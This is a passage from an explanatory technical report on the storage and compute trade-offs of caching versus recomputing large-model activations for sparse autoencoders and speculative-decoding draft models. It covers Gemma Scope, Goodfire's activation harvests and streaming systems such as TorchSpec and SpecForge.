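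Developers of other tools haven't settled on one method. vLLM's *Speculators v0.5.0* (2026) added support for both online and offline modes through the same code, so a project can switch between them. In online mode, the program can delete each set of hidden states as soon as the draft has used it. SGLang's *Training* guide recommends online mode for people with enough GPUs but little disk space, and offline mode for people with enough disk space but few GPUs.

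The disk space needed for offline mode is best estimated from the average length of the texts. For 50,000 samples with Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's *Train Eagle-3 Model Offline* gives 1.6 TB if the samples average 1,024 tokens and 13 TB if every sample has 8,192. Both figures include four vectors per token, probably because the tool also saves the last layer's output, from which it can calculate the probabilities. Saving that vector takes much less space than saving a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same format would need 3.4 TB at the shorter length.

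### Whether recomputation returns the same numbers

Recomputed activations differ slightly from cached ones because the computer rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 in bf16 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

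Each number that a block adds to the residual stream is a sum of thousands of products, and several settings affect the order in which the GPUs add them. A kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into tiles and may divide it differently for a batch of 4 texts than for a batch of 64. Another version of the software or another type of GPU may use a different kernel. The number of GPUs also affects the order, because tensor parallelism adds four partial sums with four GPUs and eight with eight.

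Kernels usually keep their running totals in fp32, so the differences are much smaller than in the example. Occasionally, though, a difference still changes how a value rounds to bf16, and later layers carry the change forward. Liu and colleagues found that answer lengths varied with batch size, which shows that such differences can eventually change the text a model writes.

NVIDIA's cached output probabilities may differ from those in online training. NVIDIA describes the two as numerically identical because both modes use the same function to calculate them. However, the program then converts the results to the cache's number format, and the function's inputs may already differ if the large model ran with another batch size or number of GPUs.

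These rounding differences seem harmless for draft models. TIDE records activations during text generation, in batches that change as users come and go, while SpecForge's offline mode computes them in a prefill, yet Park and colleagues found similar accuracy with the two methods. Most probes and steering vectors should also tolerate differences of this size, since 8-bit storage affected them little in Yeung's tests.

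An SAE's individual features are more sensitive. In Yeung's experiment, changing one stored value in a million altered about 30% of the features, so recomputing with a different batch size could easily do the same. This complicates controlled experiments, though it doesn't make the new SAE worse. If a researcher trains two SAEs that differ in one setting and recomputes the activations for each, some of the differences between their features may come from rounding. Training both from the same cache, or from the same stream at the same time, removes that source of variation.

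Recomputing activations exactly requires keeping the software version, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the padding the same. Some programs offer kernels that add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, but these are usually slower. A researcher can test with little compute whether a setup is reproducible by running a thousand texts twice, in differently sized batches, and comparing the results bit for bit.

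A cache returns the same numbers every time, even if they are wrong. If a caching run stops halfway and someone restarts it with another dataset or shuffling seed, the new files can have the same shape as the old ones. NVIDIA's program therefore saves its settings with the cache and does not continue if they have changed. vLLM's tool has an optional check that each file contains the right tokens and the expected number of vectors. Neither check would detect that the program saved the wrong layer. Comparing the cached vectors with freshly computed ones, as recommended earlier, can detect this if the comparison allows for rounding differences.

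## What large projects report about their activation stores

Several teams have published accounts of how they handled activations from billions of tokens. Each account covers one team's work on its own hardware, and none reports a controlled comparison of storing and recomputing activations, so the accounts can't show which method is better. They do provide a check on the calculations so far, and they describe practical problems that the calculations leave out.

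### Gemma Scope: about ten SAEs per stored site

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and a store of about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations. The SAEs cover the attention head outputs, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, plus a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The smallest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

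The team stored everything in fp32. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide, so one layer for 8 billion tokens takes

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 = 115 TB

or 104 TiB, close to the 100 TiB in the paper. Storing 16-bit numbers would have halved this.

The main release has more than 400 SAEs, but the team trained most of them at several levels of sparsity, bringing the total to over 2,000. The two smaller models have 204 combinations of layer and site between them, so the team trained about ten SAEs for each combination.

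This reuse is the main reason to store the activations on disk. One forward pass over 8 billion tokens through both models takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The whole project used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² operations, so running the models once took 0.3% of the total. Running them again for each of the 2,000 SAEs would have taken about 8 × 10²² operations, even if each run stopped at the layer whose activations were needed, and would have more than doubled the project's total computation.

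Training all ten SAEs for a site on one stream of activations would have avoided most of this repetition without a large store. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that on-the-fly generation would be better for a team that knew all its settings in advance, but they wanted to vary the sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they liked. They also say that limited disk space or slow disks would favour on-the-fly generation.

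Reading the data fast enough was a separate problem. One SAE with 131,072 features processed 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds, so it needed to read data at about 1.3 GB/s. Ten such SAEs reading separately would have needed 13 GB/s for a single site.

The team solved this by having the training jobs share their reads. A data server loads batches from disk into a buffer, sends them to every job that requests them, and replaces the oldest batches with new ones. Each site has several servers, each reading its own part of the data, so the disks work in parallel. Some jobs fall behind because their SAEs are larger or they crash. Each job tracks the batches it has processed, and the servers go through the data again to supply any it missed.

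As a side effect, SAEs for the same site may be trained on different vectors, or on the same vectors in a different order. Yeung found that tiny changes early in training can alter many of an SAE's features. Some differences between two Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore come from the order of the data rather than from their sparsity.

### Whether disks were really cheaper

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expect this to hold in general, but at the cloud prices used earlier, storing one site of Gemma 2 9B in fp32 for 10 days costs as much as three forward passes.

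The likely explanation is that Google owns its disks. If a hard drive costs $20 per TB and lasts five years, the drive alone costs about $0.33 per TB per month, compared with $23 for cloud storage. Storing one site for 10 days would then cost about a twentieth as much as a forward pass, as the team claims, but storing it for 100 days would cost nearly half as much. The team's forward passes may also have cost more than estimated here.

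The claim is more plausible for Llama 3.3 70B, because each stored byte saves more computation. With the same $20 drives, storing one bf16 layer for 100 days would cost about a fifteenth as much as a forward pass. A university with its own disks could reasonably follow Google's example, but a group that rents storage would need to redo the calculation with its own prices.

### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

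The second release, from December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 PB of data and trained over a trillion parameters. It doesn't specify how much of the data was activations.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives no token counts, disk total or storage format, but says that the training method was largely the same as before. If the team again used 8 billion tokens and fp32, the four vectors per layer needed for its SAEs and transcoders would take about 80 PB across the five models, so activations could account for most of the 110 PB.

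The new release also includes SAEs for the chat versions of the models. To make these, the team had the models answer prompts from public datasets and continued training the existing SAEs on the resulting conversations, which required extra activations.

The team also trained crosscoders, which learn shared features from several layers at once, on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. It trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues explain that the number of weights in these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers.

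### The same design at 70 billion parameters

In Llama 3.3 70B, all three of the Gemma Scope sites are 8,192 numbers wide. Storing them in bf16 for 4 billion tokens would take

3 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 × 4 × 10⁹ = 15.7 PB

or twice that in fp32. Eight H100s could run the model over this text in about 50 hours, but they would produce 88 GB/s. At NVIDIA's best write target of 20 GB/s for one server, saving the data would take nine days.

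The table compares ways to train ten SAEs on each of the 240 combinations of layer and site, at the index price for GPUs and the cloud price for storage. It leaves out the cost of training the SAEs.

| Method | Forward passes | GPU cost | Storage for a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute separately for every SAE | 1,215 | $1.32 million | almost $0 | $1.32 million |
| Store every site at once | 1 | $1,100 | $362,000 | $363,000 |
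| Recompute once per site and share the stream | 121.5 | $132,000 | almost $0 | $132,000 |
| Store one layer and compute the next from it | 1 | $1,100 | at most $6,000 | $7,100 |

Training all 2,400 SAEs with 131,072 features each would take about 65,000 GPU-hours and cost $178,000. Storing the activations from every site would cost twice as much.

The last row is the layer-by-layer method described earlier, with three sites instead of one. Finishing all 80 layers in a month would take about 90 GPUs, at nine hours per layer. Storing everything would let different people work on different layers in any order, which may be worth the cost in a large organisation.

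### Goodfire's overnight harvest

A project that needs only one layer can store far less. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire saved one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 TB after compression. A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations, and ten servers finished the job in six hours.

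These figures are consistent. The model's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, so in bf16 the uncompressed data would be

3 × 10⁹ × 7,168 × 2 = 43 TB

Compression therefore saved about 23%, which is plausible for a lossless method, though the post doesn't name the one used. The ten nodes each produced 0.2 GB/s, for a total of 2 GB/s. This total only matches NVIDIA's lowest write target for a single server, so saving one layer put little strain on the storage.

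The harvest used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost at least $1,300 at the H100 index price. Storing 33 TB for a month costs about $760, so keeping the activations would cost less than harvesting them again, even to train just one more SAE a few weeks later.

Goodfire says SAEs for smaller models can use tens of millions of tokens but a model this large needs billions. It reports no test with fewer tokens, and the replay experiments suggest a small dictionary might need far fewer. On Llama 3.3 70B, a harvest of the same number of tokens would fill 49 TB in bf16 and take about 37 hours on eight H100s.

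### From GPU memory to disk

To get this speed, Goodfire modified SGLang, the program that also runs the large model in SpecForge. To keep the model from waiting for the slower links to the disk, Goodfire's program moves the data in stages:

1. The program copies the layer's activations to a reserved buffer in GPU memory. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can continue straight away.
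2. It adds a small record to a queue. The record gives the location of the copy, the texts it came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to pinned host memory. The operating system can't move pinned memory elsewhere, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
4. Another thread sorts the vectors by text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

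Goodfire read the residual stream after the feed-forward block had added its output and the GPUs had combined their partial sums, when every GPU has the complete vector. Goodfire also prepared the texts in advance and used only prefill, so it could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up decoding.

SGLang rearranges texts to keep the GPUs busy, which makes the vectors harder to sort. Suppose a batch has texts of 500, 1,200 and 300 tokens. SGLang joins their vectors into one array of 2,000, so vector 1,750 belongs to the 50th token of the third text. It also cuts long texts into chunks. If the chunks have 4,096 tokens, the first vector in a text's third chunk belongs to token 8,193.

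Goodfire's program labels each vector with its text's identifier, its position and the chunk number. Without these labels, the vectors might still work for training an SAE, but nobody could tell which words activate a feature. Probes would also fail, because the program couldn't match activations to the right examples.

### Streaming without a disk

Draft models need several layers and often much longer texts. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* describes a system for training EAGLE-3 draft models for Kimi K2.5, which is as wide as K2 Thinking. It uses three residual stream vectors per token, plus the last layer's output. For a text of 131,072 tokens, these take

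4 × 7,168 × 2 × 131,072 = 7.5 GB

or 7 GiB, which the post rounds to 7 GB. It estimates 700 TB for 100,000 texts of this length. In the same format, each such text would take 8.6 GB with Llama 3.3 70B.

TorchSpec avoids the disk by sending activations straight from the GPUs that run the large model to those that train the draft model. The data passes through Mooncake, a system originally built to move key-value caches between machines. Where the network supports it, one machine can write into another's GPU memory without involving the CPUs.

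The 700 TB figure is an extreme case. The actual training run used 600,000 texts averaging 10,000 tokens each, or 6 billion tokens in total. Storing all the activations would have taken 344 TB. At the cloud price, this would cost about $7,900 a month, nearly twice the cost of the run's 1,500 GPU-hours at the H100 index price. (The run used H200s, which usually cost more.) Storing the activations would therefore make sense only if the team planned to train several drafts on the same data.

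PyTorch gives another reason for using separate GPUs. Kimi K2.5's weights take up about 575 GB, which leaves only 8 GB free on each of eight H100s. This limited the team to training a draft model on texts of at most 4,096 tokens. The reason is weaker for Llama 3.3 70B, because its weights leave about 62 GB free on each GPU.

LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* describes a similar design for SpecForge. Earlier versions could run the large model inside the training program, but online training now always runs it on separate servers. These servers write activations to Mooncake and send the trainers only short references to them. Each trainer fetches the activations when it is ready for them. Offline training from saved files is still available.

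LMSYS reports a preliminary speed gain of about 10% over the earlier version in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, using three servers for the large model and five trainers. It attributes the gain to a better balance between producing and using activations, and the best balance will differ for other models.

LMSYS also found that the choice of training text matters more than how the machines are arranged. Draft models worked best when the large model had generated the responses in their training data.

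### What can go wrong with a short-lived buffer

If training slows down, the buffer can fill up. With the EAGLE-3 format, Llama 3.3 70B would produce about 1.5 GB/s on eight H100s, enough to fill a 500 GB buffer in under six minutes. SpecForge pauses the servers when the amount of waiting data reaches an upper limit and resumes them when it falls to a lower one. If the servers are too slow, the trainers have to wait.

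SpecForge deletes activations only after the training step that uses them is complete and the program has recorded which texts it used. If it deleted them as soon as a trainer had read them, a crash during that step would lose them. After an interruption, the program can skip the recorded texts and continue with the rest.

The record of completed texts also has to match the saved draft model. If the last saved copy of the model is an hour old but the record is up to date, the program will restart by skipping an hour's worth of texts that the restored model was not trained on.

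If a server fails, SpecForge passes its unfinished texts to the other servers. It stops the run when no servers are left or when one text has failed too many times. If the machine that holds the buffer fails, the large model may have to process some texts again, with the small rounding differences described earlier.

A disk store makes most of these failures less serious, because the trainer can reread the data after a restart. It also lets researchers return months later to examine the exact vectors behind a surprising result. TIDE, which uses a half-terabyte buffer for Llama 3.3 70B, does not allow this later examination.

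### Published projects on 70-billion-parameter models

In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the best-known SAE for the running example. The SAE takes the residual stream at layer 50 as input and has an average of 121 active features per token. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations.

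Neither this post nor the Goodfire model card gives the number of tokens, the precision of the activations or the amount of storage. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* doesn't either, though it describes the dataset as comparably limited. If the conversations averaged 500 tokens and Goodfire used them all, one layer's activations would take 8.2 TB in bf16.

The released file is 4.3 GB and contains 32-bit numbers, according to Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. An encoder and a decoder for 65,536 features would have 2 × 8,192 × 65,536 weights and take up 4.3 GB, so the dictionary almost certainly has 65,536 features. At the replay study's ratio of 1,250 activations per feature, the SAE would need about 82 million vectors, or 1.3 TB in bf16. The file's original name follows the Hugging Face convention of counting layers from zero, so "layer 50" is the 51st layer.

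Other projects used much less data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on 5 million activations from layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. These activations take 164 GB in fp32 and would fit on an ordinary drive. There are only about 150 activations per feature, so a store this small is better suited to comparing methods than to finding rare features.

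*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trained SAEs on all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Each SAE had 8,192 features, the same as the model's width. At the replay study's ratio, SAEs of this size would need about 10 million activations per layer, which would take up about 13 TB in bf16 across all layers.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B on a single H200 but trained SAEs only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 million activations for each. The 70B model's bf16 weights would fill all 141 GB of an H200's memory, so the model probably ran at lower precision.

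Some newer methods train a language model to explain activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to answer questions about activations from three layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Training used about 65 million tokens and 90 H200-hours. Saving a vector for every token at all three layers would have taken only 3.2 TB in bf16.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* lists a pair for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. The first model has 71 billion parameters, and the second has 47 billion because it needs only the layers up to layer 53.

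Storing activations helps less with these methods than with an SAE. A team can train an SAE on saved activations using a small machine, but these methods require one or two very large models in GPU memory during training. Training the describing model also involves generating several descriptions of each activation, which is slow, so computing the activations is a smaller share of the total work.

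Caching is more useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. Karvonen and colleagues compare smaller models by subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same prompt. The bf16 weights of two 70-billion-parameter models would take 282 GB together, but a researcher could run the first model, save its activations, and then load the second in its place.

### Using someone else's copy of the model

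Researchers without enough GPUs can sometimes get activations from a remote service. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research project in the United States, runs large open models and lets researchers send code that reads or changes activations during a forward pass. The code can do part of the analysis on the server and return only the result. For example, code that builds steering vectors for every layer of Llama 3.3 70B could return two averages per layer, a total of 5.2 MB in fp32. Downloading the residual stream at every layer in bf16 would transfer 1.31 TB per million tokens.

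Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers remote access to Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Each request can contain up to four prompts of up to 256 tokens each and returns the most active features. A million tokens would take almost 1,000 requests, so the service suits small studies better than large datasets.

Remote services can also close. Goodfire introduced Ember as the first hosted service of this kind and offered Llama 3.3 70B on it, but by February 2026 it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Anyone who can run the model can still use the released SAE, but researchers who rely on a remote service should save any results they may need again.

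Features take much less space to save than activations. With 65,536 features, 2 bytes can identify each one and another 2 bytes can hold its value. An average token has 121 active features, so its record takes 484 bytes, about a thirty-fourth of the size of the original bf16 vector. These records are enough to find texts in which a feature is active, but they omit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct and can't be used to train a better SAE.
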